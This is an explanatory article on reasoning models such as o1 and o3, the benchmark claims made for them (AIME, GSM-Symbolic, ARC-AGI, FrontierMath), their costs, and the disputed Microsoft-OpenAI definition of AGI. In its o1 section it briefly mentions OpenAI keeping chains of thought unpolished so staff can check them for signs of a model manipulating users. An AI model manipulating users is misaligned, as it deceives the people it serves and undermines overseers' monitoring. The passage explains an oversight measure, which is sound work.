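# Maxwell Zeff's reporting on reasoning models, benchmark claims and AGI hype

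## Maxwell Zeff's beat and the arrival of o1 in 2024

Maxwell Zeff covers the business of artificial intelligence for WIRED. In July 2024 he moved from the technology site Gizmodo to TechCrunch, a news site about start-ups and the tech industry (Roush, 2024, *TechCrunch hires Zeff as a senior writer*). His beat there was AI and consumer news. Quartz's author page *Maxwell Zeff* lists two dozen of his pieces from that spring, including one on air fryers and one on OpenAI's use of YouTube videos as training data. He left TechCrunch at the end of October 2025 (Roush, 2025, *Zeff departs TechCrunch for new opportunity*) and started at WIRED on 17 November. In its hiring memo, WIRED praised his scoops about AI start-ups and the people who run them (reprinted in Roush, 2025, *Wired hires features editor, AI reporter*).

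Zeff was working at TechCrunch when the AI industry turned to reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of them, o1, in September 2024 and announced its successor, o3, that December. This account draws on works that cite or describe Zeff's articles and on the evidence he covered, not on the articles themselves.

### How a reasoning model works

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. People had been getting a cruder version of the same effect since 2022 by adding "think step by step" to their questions, as the developer Simon Willison explained in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024).

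With o1, OpenAI made chain-of-thought reasoning part of training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes the method as large-scale reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. The post gives no algorithm, but in general, the model attempts a problem by writing a chain of thought and then an answer. A checker scores the answer, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make chains like the successful ones more likely. According to OpenAI, o1 learned over many rounds to break difficult steps into easier ones, identify its mistakes, and drop approaches that weren't working.

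The recipe needs answers that a checker can mark right or wrong. Michael Saxon, a graduate student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told IEEE Spectrum that developers have therefore trained reasoning models mainly on math, code and logic puzzles, and that the models tend to treat every question as if it were one of those. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, a paper from December 2024, gives an example. It reports that o1-like models asked for the sum of 2 and 3 used 1,953% more tokens than conventional models, or about 20 times as many, to reach the same answer. One response worked through 13 separate solutions.

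Willison noted on launch day that OpenAI billed developers for o1's chain of thought as ordinary output and suggested budgeting about 25,000 tokens for it. At the launch price of $60 per million output tokens, that budget comes to $1.50 a question. Answers took from a few seconds to several minutes.

OpenAI charged customers for o1's chain of thought but showed them only a summary written by a model. Its main argument was safety. Staff might one day want to read the chain for signs that a model is manipulating a user, and this check works only if the model has not been trained to make its chain presentable. Without that training, the chain may contain things the company does not want customers to see. OpenAI also cited competitive advantage, which Willison took to mean stopping rivals from training on o1's reasoning. He was unhappy with the decision because a developer who runs a complicated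 prompt wants to know how the model arrived at its answer.

### Test-time compute and the logarithmic chart

Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, rather than during training. A longer chain of thought uses more of it, as does asking the same question many times and combining the answers. OpenAI's launch post included a chart of o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam against test-time compute, and the points rise in roughly a straight line.

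The compute axis is logarithmic, though, so each step along it multiplies the compute by a fixed factor. A straight line on such a chart means roughly

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(compute),

where a and b are constants. Going from an amount of compute C₁ to a larger amount C₂ then gains b · log₁₀(C₂/C₁) points. Only the ratio between the two amounts matters, so every equal gain costs the same *multiple* of what came before it.

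Suppose b is 10 points and a dollar of compute buys 40% accuracy. Then 50% costs $10, 60% costs $100 and 70% costs $1,000. The first ten extra points cost $9 and the third ten cost $900. (These figures are invented. OpenAI put no numbers on the compute axis, so outsiders could not work out the real multiple.)

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) argues that many people misread charts like OpenAI's. Readers are used to a logarithmic vertical axis, as in charts of Moore's law, where a straight line means exponential improvement. On OpenAI's chart the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means that steady improvement requires exponentially more computation. Other researchers had run ordinary language models on benchmark problems hundreds or thousands of times, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, and their results also looked like straight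 lines over the middle of the range. The shape of OpenAI's line therefore cannot show that o1 does better than brute force. The article's guess is that it does, partly because o1 took so long to develop.

Test-time compute can still be worth its price. A tenfold bill is absurd for adding 2 and 3, but it may be trivial for a question whose answer is worth a lot. Forethought also estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of about four each year, which would cancel a tenfold increase in roughly 20 months. However, that estimate comes from trends in training, and Forethought acknowledges that the cost of answering questions may not follow them.

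### What the launch numbers measured

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI launched o1-preview, an early version of o1, and o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. The most widely repeated figure came from the launch announcement, in which OpenAI (2024) wrote that "the reasoning model" scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general-purpose model at the time.

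The exam was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 15 problems with whole-number answers. The 83% score belonged to the full o1, which was still in development and was not one of the two models people could use that day. The score came from a majority vote, in which the model answered each problem 64 times and its most common answer counted. The appendix to OpenAI's technical post reports results separately for each version and method.

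| Model | One attempt per problem | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview (released that day) | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 (unreleased) | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Comparing 83% with 13% is methodologically fair, since both scores used 64 votes per problem, but the 83% came from a product that nobody outside OpenAI could buy. A customer who asked once got the middle row's 44.6%. A ChatGPT subscriber could not easily have copied the voting, because one problem required 64 messages and OpenAI limited o1-preview to 30 a week at launch, raising the limit to 50 within days. The technical post also gives a 93% score, for which o1 made 1,000 attempts at each problem and a second system picked among them.

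Gizmodo's *OpenAI Releases Its Highly Anticipated GPT-o1 Model* credited o1-preview with the 83% and with a place in the 89th percentile of Codeforces programming contests. Both figures belong to the full o1; o1-preview reached the 62nd percentile on Codeforces. The mix-up was easy to make because the 83% appeared in a post titled "Introducing OpenAI o1-preview". It hardly matters on some tests, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where o1-preview scored 73.3% with one attempt and the full o1 scored 77.3%.

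Even the lowest fair comparison, 44.6% against 9.3%, was a very large jump for one release. OpenAI did not claim o1-preview was better at everything. The model could not browse the web or accept files, and the company expected GPT-4o to be more capable "for many common cases" in the near term. In blind comparisons, human raters preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some kinds of writing.

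The Decoder's *Users share initial reactions to OpenAI's new "o1" AI model* found that first reactions were mixed. Even Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, called o1 impressive. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Willison (2024) quoted three days after the launch, likened working with it to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". He said it could reach a correct solution with a lot of prodding but did not come up with the key ideas, though he still rated it above earlier models. Jason Wei, who had helped to build o1 at OpenAI, admitted that it was not easy to find questions where GPT-4o failed, o1 succeeded and he could grade the answer. ARC Prize ran o1 on its ARC-AGI puzzles, which test whether a system can learn a new rule from a few examples, and o1 got only modest scores.

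TechCrunch published "First Impressions of OpenAI o1: An AI Designed to Overthink It" on 13 September. The article fits Zeff's beat, but his authorship is unconfirmed because We Count's entry for it in a catalogue of learning resources lists the outlet but no author.

### GSM-Symbolic and the replies to it

A month after the launch, a group based mainly at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the best-known challenge to the idea that such models reason at all. Popular benchmarks leak into training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory. To test this, the group took 100 questions from GSM8K, a public benchmark of grade-school word problems, turned each into a template with changeable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. A model that understands a question should get the new versions right about as often as the original.

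They tested 25 models, and most did somewhat worse on the new versions. Scores fell more on a variant called GSM-NoOp, which adds a detail that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and gave 185. Another question is about what a shopper should pay now, with the added detail that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview wrongly took 10% off.

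With such details added, o1-preview scored 77.4%, down from 94.9% on ordinary GSM8K. Press reports quoted this drop of 17.5 percentage points as 17.5%. On the new versions of the questions without the irrelevant details, o1-preview scored 92.7%, so the details account for about 15 points of the drop and the change of questions for the rest. The drop from ordinary GSM8K was 29.1 points for o1-mini, 32.1 for GPT-4o and 65.7 for Phi-3-mini, the largest drop.

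Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current language models cannot reason logically and instead reproduce steps they have seen in training. Their results for o1-preview fit this hypothesis poorly. When they made the questions harder by adding clauses that affected the answer, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 88.0%, while o1-preview's rose from 92.7% to 94.0%. o1-preview also kept a larger share of its score on GSM-NoOp than any other model they tested.

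The first serious reply was *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR Blogposts article in which Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov pointed out that a score on 100 questions varies by chance. If a model has an 80% chance on each question, the standard deviation of its score is √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points, so anything from 72 to 88 is unremarkable. Testing each model separately, they found no significant difference between the old and new questions for 21 of the 25 models, while three did worse on the new questions and one did better. They also suspected that the new questions involved harder arithmetic. In the original paper's showcase template, the total was 62 toys in the old question and ranged from 100 to 500 in the new ones.

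Mirzadeh and colleagues answered in a later version of the paper. They argued that a true reasoner who can solve a question should solve it every time the names change, so modeling its answers as weighted coin tosses makes little sense. They conceded that the results were not significant under their critics' assumptions. They replied to the point about the sums that the models they checked were almost perfect at arithmetic of that size.

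The dispute over the sums has since gone largely against them. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-ran 20 of the open-weight models (those with published trained parameters) using a method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only 8 showed a significant change. The new questions also had measurably larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for that removed the effect in half of the remaining cases.

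These corrections don't affect the o1-preview result. Długosz and colleagues did not test OpenAI's models or the irrelevant details, and Ivanova and colleagues found that the drop on GSM-NoOp was significant for every model. The cause of that drop is in doubt, however. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that many of the added details were ambiguous and that a sensible reader might well use them. Apple never released the GSM-NoOp questions, so for the post, one AI model wrote new distracting details and another judged which were truly irrelevant. Only 117 of 945 passed. On the unfiltered set, GPT-4o's score fell about as much as it had in Apple's study. On the filtered set, GPT-4o and two Claude models from Anthropic lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

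That is good evidence that current models can ignore a plainly irrelevant detail, but weaker evidence about models in 2024. The filter may have kept the details that are easiest to ignore, and when a second model did the judging, it let through 36% instead of 12%. Ambiguity also does not explain Apple's published examples, since a small kiwi still counts as a kiwi, and o1-preview answered a question about today's prices with last year's. Most likely, o1-preview made some real mistakes of this kind and the 17.5 points overstate how many, though nobody can say by how much without the original questions.

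Some reasoning models still have this weakness. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) altered the presentation of the 2024 AIME problems in 14 ways. Frontier models held up, but open-weight reasoning models lost up to 55% of their accuracy on average. On its *o1-preview* page, Epoch AI ranks o1-preview 151st of 247 models, down from 2nd of 71 at its release. The model scored 31% on a mock AIME, where the current best score is 100%.

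## o3's ARC-AGI scores and how their meaning changed, from December 2024

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three months after launching o1. Zeff and his TechCrunch colleague Kyle Wiggers covered the news in "OpenAI announces new o3 models". Until the public could use o3 in April 2025, most outsiders had little to judge it by except benchmark scores. The most striking score was on ARC-AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind that benchmark, ran the test itself and now calls the version it tested o3-preview.

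### The test and the two scores

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar kinds of tasks. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to mirror the grid or change every cell of one colour to another. The solver must work out the rule from the examples and apply it to a new grid. The solver fails the task if even one cell is wrong. The rules draw only on basic ideas, such as objects and simple geometry, so specialist knowledge helps little.

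Language models had done badly on ARC-AGI. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet gave GPT-3's score in 2020 as 0% and GPT-4o's in 2024 as 5%. The best score for o1 was 32%. On the same kind of task, o3-preview scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power.

Both scores come from 100 "semi-private" tasks, which ARC Prize does not publish. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the tasks to a company's servers, so it cannot guarantee that they stay secret.

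The model tried each task 6 times in the cheaper run, using about 335,000 tokens per task, and 1,024 times in the expensive run, using about 57 million. Both work out to about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra computing power went to more attempts rather than longer ones.

If accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, as in OpenAI's chart for o1, the gain for each tenfold increase is

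(87.5 − 75.7) / log₁₀(172) = 11.8 / 2.24 ≈ 5.3 points.

This only describes the two results. A straight line fits any two points, so two results cannot show that the gains follow a logarithmic curve or predict what another tenfold increase would bring. Like scores on GSM-Symbolic's 100 questions, these scores also vary by chance, with a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 4 points.

ARC Prize labelled the model "tuned" because OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of 400 tasks. That set is meant for training and did not include the 100 test tasks, so using it did not expose the answers, but it did give o3-preview examples of the format. OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside the company could say how much it helped.

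### Chollet's reading and "o3 Is Not AGI"

Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and argued that GPT-4 could not have reached the same score with any amount of extra compute. In his account, an ordinary language model stores a vast number of small programs learned from human text, applies the one that fits the prompt, and fails when none fits. He proposed that o3 builds a new program while answering by searching through possible chains of thought, probably with a second model judging which ones look promising.

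He acknowledged that this mechanism was speculation. He thought the search explained why one task could take tens of millions of tokens, but 1,024 separate attempts of 56,000 tokens each would use as many without any elaborate search. His more general point, that test-time reasoning made the difference, has better support. As of March 2026, language models without test-time reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the test.

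Chollet also wrote that o3 was not AGI. Even with the larger budget, it failed about 9% of the public tasks, including some that people find easy. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, was reassured to find that he could solve one of them, which only required drawing a line between blue squares and recolouring the rectangles it crossed. Chollet expected o3 to score below 30% on the planned ARC-AGI-2, where he thought a smart person would get over 95%. He would consider AGI achieved when people could no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

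Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud, of the Lab42 research institute in Davos, were more critical in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence: OpenAI's o3 Is Not AGI* (2025). They define intelligence as the ability to create new skills for unfamiliar conditions. By their definition, an agent is more intelligent if it can reach more varied goals, in more varied worlds, more efficiently and with less prior knowledge. They argue that ARC-AGI does not measure this well, for two reasons.

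- The framing of the problem is always the same. A solver needs to pick the right combination from a small, finite set of operations on grids, and never has to decide what kind of problem it faces.
- A solver can check its work. It can try any candidate rule on the example pairs and discard it if it fails, as many times as its budget allows. Most real situations are less forgiving: pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink.

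Together, these features let a system score well by trying enormous numbers of combinations. Pfister and Jud conclude that o3 did this, and that the method cannot lead to AGI because most problems offer neither a ready-made set of operations nor free attempts.

The criticism of the benchmark is persuasive because a system does not need general intelligence to do well on it. Chollet himself reported that simple enumeration could reach up to 50% on ARC-AGI-1, and that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries reached 81% on a private set.

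The argument about o3 is weaker. Pfister and Jud's evidence for how it works is Chollet's description, which he had offered as a guess. The cheaper run also weakens their argument, because it reached 75.7% with six samples per task, so massive sampling accounts for at most the last 11.8 points. A sample of 56,000 tokens can hold perhaps a few dozen of the largest grids, far too few for a blind search through combinations of operations, so the model must have generated good candidate rules.

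It is also unclear how much it matters that answers can be checked. This is often possible in mathematics and programming too, and a system that was good only at such problems would still be very useful, though not general. Pfister and Jud set out to refute the claim of generality, which Chollet had not made.

### What one task cost

ARC Prize required a cost figure alongside each score, and the cost soon drew its own news coverage. Landymore's *OpenAI’s Latest AI Can Cost More Than $1,000 Per Query* credited TechCrunch with reporting it but did not name the journalist, so it is unclear from the article whether Zeff wrote the TechCrunch story.

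OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so any estimate of its cost in dollars had to use another model's price. The high-compute run used 5.7 billion tokens on 100 tasks, or 57 million per task. ARC Prize first applied o1's price of about $60 per million tokens. It switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1, on 24 March 2025, and to that of o3-pro on 10 December 2025.

| Price borrowed from | Per million tokens | 6 samples, cost per task | 1,024 samples, cost per task |
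|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| o1-pro | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| o3-pro | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The amount of computation is the same in every row. The reported cost per task rose from about $3,400 in early 2025 to $34,000 that spring because the assumed price changed. Pfister and Jud's figure of $3,460 comes from the first period and differs slightly from the table because they multiplied the cost of the cheaper run by 172.

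The choice of price also affected whether the 75.7% score qualified for ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which had a $10,000 limit. The 100 tasks cost about $2,000 at o1's price, but would have cost about $20,000 at o1-pro's.

ARC Prize's current table mixes two of these prices. Three of its four rows use $80 per million tokens, but the row for the cheaper run on 400 public tasks lists $66,772 for 111 million tokens, or about $600 per million. At $80 it would be $8,880. The original figure, which Willison recorded on the day, was $6,677, or about $60 per million. He multiplied it by 172 to estimate a cost of $1.15 million for the expensive public run, but at $60 per million, the token count ARC Prize lists for that run works out to about half as much.

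At any of these prices, o3-preview cost more than human labour. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a task, and the 87.5% run cost at least 680 times as much. Chollet predicted that the cost would fall quickly, and in December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher on ARC-AGI-1 for about $12 a task. Most of that saving came from running far fewer attempts in parallel, so computation itself had not become hundreds of times cheaper.

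### The released o3 and the FrontierMath dispute

OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports a new test at three settings, which control how much the model reasons before answering. The released o3 scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at the low setting and 53% at medium, and below 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at both.

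At the high setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize refused to count this as a score because earlier answers were more often correct and the unanswered tasks tended to be ones that weaker settings also failed. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%, which would be just as misleading in the other direction.

A fall from 87.5% to 53% looks like evidence that the first score was false, but the two models differed in at least five ways:

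- OpenAI used a different underlying model for the released version.
- The released o3 could take images as input, while o3-preview handled only text.
- OpenAI gave the released o3 less test-time compute.
- OpenAI had trained o3-preview directly on ARC-AGI tasks. It said it had not done this with the released o3, although some tasks had probably reached the training data indirectly because they are public.
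- OpenAI had fine-tuned the released o3 for chat and other products.

Nobody has published a test that changes one of these factors at a time, so the causes of the fall remain unknown. Both sets of scores can be accurate, because they came from different models that were, confusingly, both called o3. The December result showed what OpenAI could achieve with a specially prepared model and a very large budget, while the April scores were for the model customers could buy.

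Something similar happened with FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, mostly unpublished math problems created by the research group Epoch AI. At the December announcement, OpenAI said o3 had solved just over 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Its chart showed the result as a two-shade bar, with the full height marking the score with heavy test-time compute and the solid lower part marking a much lower score. When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April, it found that the model solved about 10%, close to that lower score.

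Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have scored higher because it used more compute or better supporting software. Epoch had also run a newer version of the benchmark with more problems. As with ARC-AGI, the lower score does not show that OpenAI invented the higher one. The chart contained a warning, but people repeated the 25% figure.

o3's FrontierMath score was also open to suspicion because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI did not disclose the funding until the day of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about it. Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement, but its access to the answers meant that someone else needed to confirm the score. The ARC-AGI result was better in this respect because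 ARC Prize held the tasks and ran the test.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids and the rule that every task should be new, but made the tasks harder to solve by brute force. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes three kinds of difficult task: those that use a shape as a symbol for something else, those that combine several interacting rules, and those with a rule that applies differently depending on the context. Reasoning models could handle one overall rule fairly well but struggled with these tasks.

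To check that people could do the tasks, ARC Prize tested 1,417 candidate tasks on 400 people. About nine or ten people attempted each task, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them solved it within two attempts. The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 is true in this sense because ARC Prize chose the tasks this way. It doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%.

In May 2025 no leading AI model scored above 5% on ARC-AGI-2, while comparable models scored between 20% and 50% on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet had forecast that o3 would score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and the released model scored well below that. Nobody has reported an ARC-AGI-2 score for o3-preview with its full budget.

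Competitors beat the benchmark in less than two years. ARC Prize runs a yearly competition in which teams submit programs that work offline with limited computing power. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the best 2025 result as 24%, at $0.20 a task. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% and received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that three other teams passed 85%.

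These are specialised systems, which supports Pfister and Jud's worry about the format. One contestant trained a 76-million-parameter model, tiny by current standards, from scratch, and it scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. That is more than ten times the released o3's score on ARC-AGI-2, yet nobody would call the small model more generally intelligent.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the old format with simple turn-based games that have no instructions and no stated goal. At each step the AI system receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions. It has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning, and then win the game.

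ARC Prize scores efficiency by comparing the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number first-time human players take. A system scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as that human baseline, so one that wins by trying everything scores badly. This answers much of Pfister and Jud's criticism, because the system has to frame the problem for itself and each attempt adds to its action count.

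The best verified score for a frontier model was 0.51% at launch and still only 7.78% in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. A harness is the software around a model that passes it each new observation and manages its memory. In theirs, the model writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. They report 99% with two of Anthropic's Claude models, whose trained parameters they left unchanged. However, that score is for the public games, and they used a second model to rerun any game that scored below 80, keeping the better result.

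OpenAI made a similar discovery with a much simpler change. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings that let the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. With both on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

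ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes that a model writes. The other, called the provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves. The table combines the September results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* with the December results that Faisal lists.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
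| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | not listed |

The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on that measure. The adapter scores are more informative about what AI can do, because a person playing the games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, and there is no good reason to deny a model the same advantage. Using the adapter was also cheaper. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with it for about $19,000, compared with 62.7% for $26,000 on the standard harness.

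ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state. Pfister and Jud had accepted that a system could avoid costly mistakes by simulating its actions first, but only in domains it already knew. GPT-6 Astra built simulations of games it had never seen from a handful of observations. Their argument may still hold for o3, since GPT-6 Astra is a much later model, but this result is strong evidence against extending it to language-model systems in general.

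ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to launch it in early 2027. It is meant to test whether AI systems can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

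## Rival models, agents and claims of AGI, from December 2024 to December 2026

On 26 December 2024, six days after OpenAI announced o3, TechCrunch published Zeff's "Microsoft and OpenAI Have a Financial Definition of AGI: Report". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most tasks. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, later cited the story when arguing that the companies use the term commercially. According to the institute's summary, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defines AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

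### The $100 billion definition

Zeff's story recounts someone else's reporting, as the last word of its title indicates. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, identifies the source as The Information, a subscription news site, and links to TechCrunch's summary for readers without a subscription. The Information based its report on documents that OpenAI gave to investors. The documents described an unpublished 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profit owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

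The phrase "only when" makes the profit a necessary condition, but it was not the only one. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. This requirement closely follows OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI Now Institute's one-line version omits the requirement, which makes the agreement sound stranger than it was.

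The companies needed a definition of AGI because Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019 on terms that would end its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison points out that the Charter's wording is too vague to settle when that happens. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly worried OpenAI would declare it too early. A profit test gave Microsoft some protection, since OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The protection was incomplete because the systems only had to be *able* to earn the sum, and people can dispute a forecast.

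The $100 billion figure makes sense as a contract term, but it is a poor measure of intelligence. A company could earn that much from a system that does one job very well, and it would earn little from one that outperformed people at everything if it gave that system away.

### Whether experts still have to verify AGI

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft that required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced new terms that removed most of the reasons for having a panel.

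| What depended on AGI | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | Continue through 2030 regardless of technical progress, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Last until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Last until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
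| Limits on the computing power Microsoft can use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology | Apply until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |

Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. That is clearly correct for the payments and the exclusive rights. But the April announcement does not mention AGI or the panel, so the end of the verification rule is an inference. The panel could still have a say over the research methods if those terms survived.

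### Altman's claims in early 2025

Ten days after Zeff's story, on 5 January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on his blog that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". There was no single traditional understanding, and news outlets explained the term differently. Time used a version of the Charter's definition. VentureBeat (2025) gave OpenAI's definition as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and Fortune (2025) described AI that can learn and perform any intellectual task a human can. A system that did most paid work well but failed at some unusual intellectual task would count as AGI under Time's definition but not Fortune's.

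The claim was also hard to test. Altman did not say that OpenAI had built AGI, or give a date for it. Some of the company's fans combined his post with teasers from OpenAI employees and concluded that AGI had arrived. On 20 January Altman told them to cut their expectations 100-fold and said that OpenAI had not built it. This did not contradict his earlier post about knowing how to build AGI, but he was now calming excitement that he and his staff had helped create. Goldman (2025), in *What OpenAI’s growing focus on product design tells us about AI’s future*, noted that by mid-February he was calling the term "AGI" not useful.

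The one forecast in Altman's post that people could check was that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, gave filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms as examples of such tasks. A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport treated the forecast as a failure in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* Altman had written "may", so strictly speaking he was not wrong, but companies plan and invest based on such statements, and few of them allow for the uncertainty.

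### The dispute over hype

The AI Now Institute objects to talk of AGI mainly because of whom it benefits. As long as AGI always seems close, the institute argues, investors keep paying for data centres and governments have an excuse not to deal with the harms of existing systems. The institute cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed AI's climate costs on the grounds that people aren't organised to solve climate change anyway. In its view, even warnings that AGI could be catastrophic help the industry, because they make its products seem powerful.

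The institute also disputes that AGI is near. It says benchmarks such as FrontierMath are a weak guide to whether AI can cure cancer, because they test only closed questions with definite answers. It points to a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It also cites scholars, including the political scientist Henry Farrell, who argue that large models can only compress and remix what people have made.

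The argument from incentives explains why companies would exaggerate but can't show that they have, since a company whose product works has the same reason to advertise it. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks because it asked about only one route to AGI. A researcher who expected AGI within five years from some new method could have given the same answer as one who thought AGI impossible. Whether reasoning models count as scaling up or as a new approach is also debatable, since their developers added a new kind of training. The point about benchmarks is sound, and o3's history on ARC-AGI supports it.

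The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose argued in March 2025 that powerful AI was coming and that people were not ready for it. This view reached a much larger audience in February 2026 through the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer's essay "Something Big Is Happening", which reportedly drew more than 80 million views. Shumer wrote that the newest models showed something like judgment, and he urged workers to start using them. That same month, Fortune (2026) reported that software engineers at major tech companies said they had stopped writing code themselves, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6.

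Such testimony carries some weight because it comes from people who use the tools every day, but their industry also sells those tools. A person can also stop typing code and still spend the day specifying, checking and correcting it. Settling the question requires measuring finished work.

### Rival reasoning models

OpenAI had the market for reasoning models largely to itself for only a few months. On the day Altman asked for lower expectations, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. Users could read its full chain of thought. DeepSeek reported a score of 79.8% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem, about the same as the finished o1. On 31 January, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and made it available to free ChatGPT users. By the end of March, xAI (Grok 3), Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro)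 had also released reasoning models.

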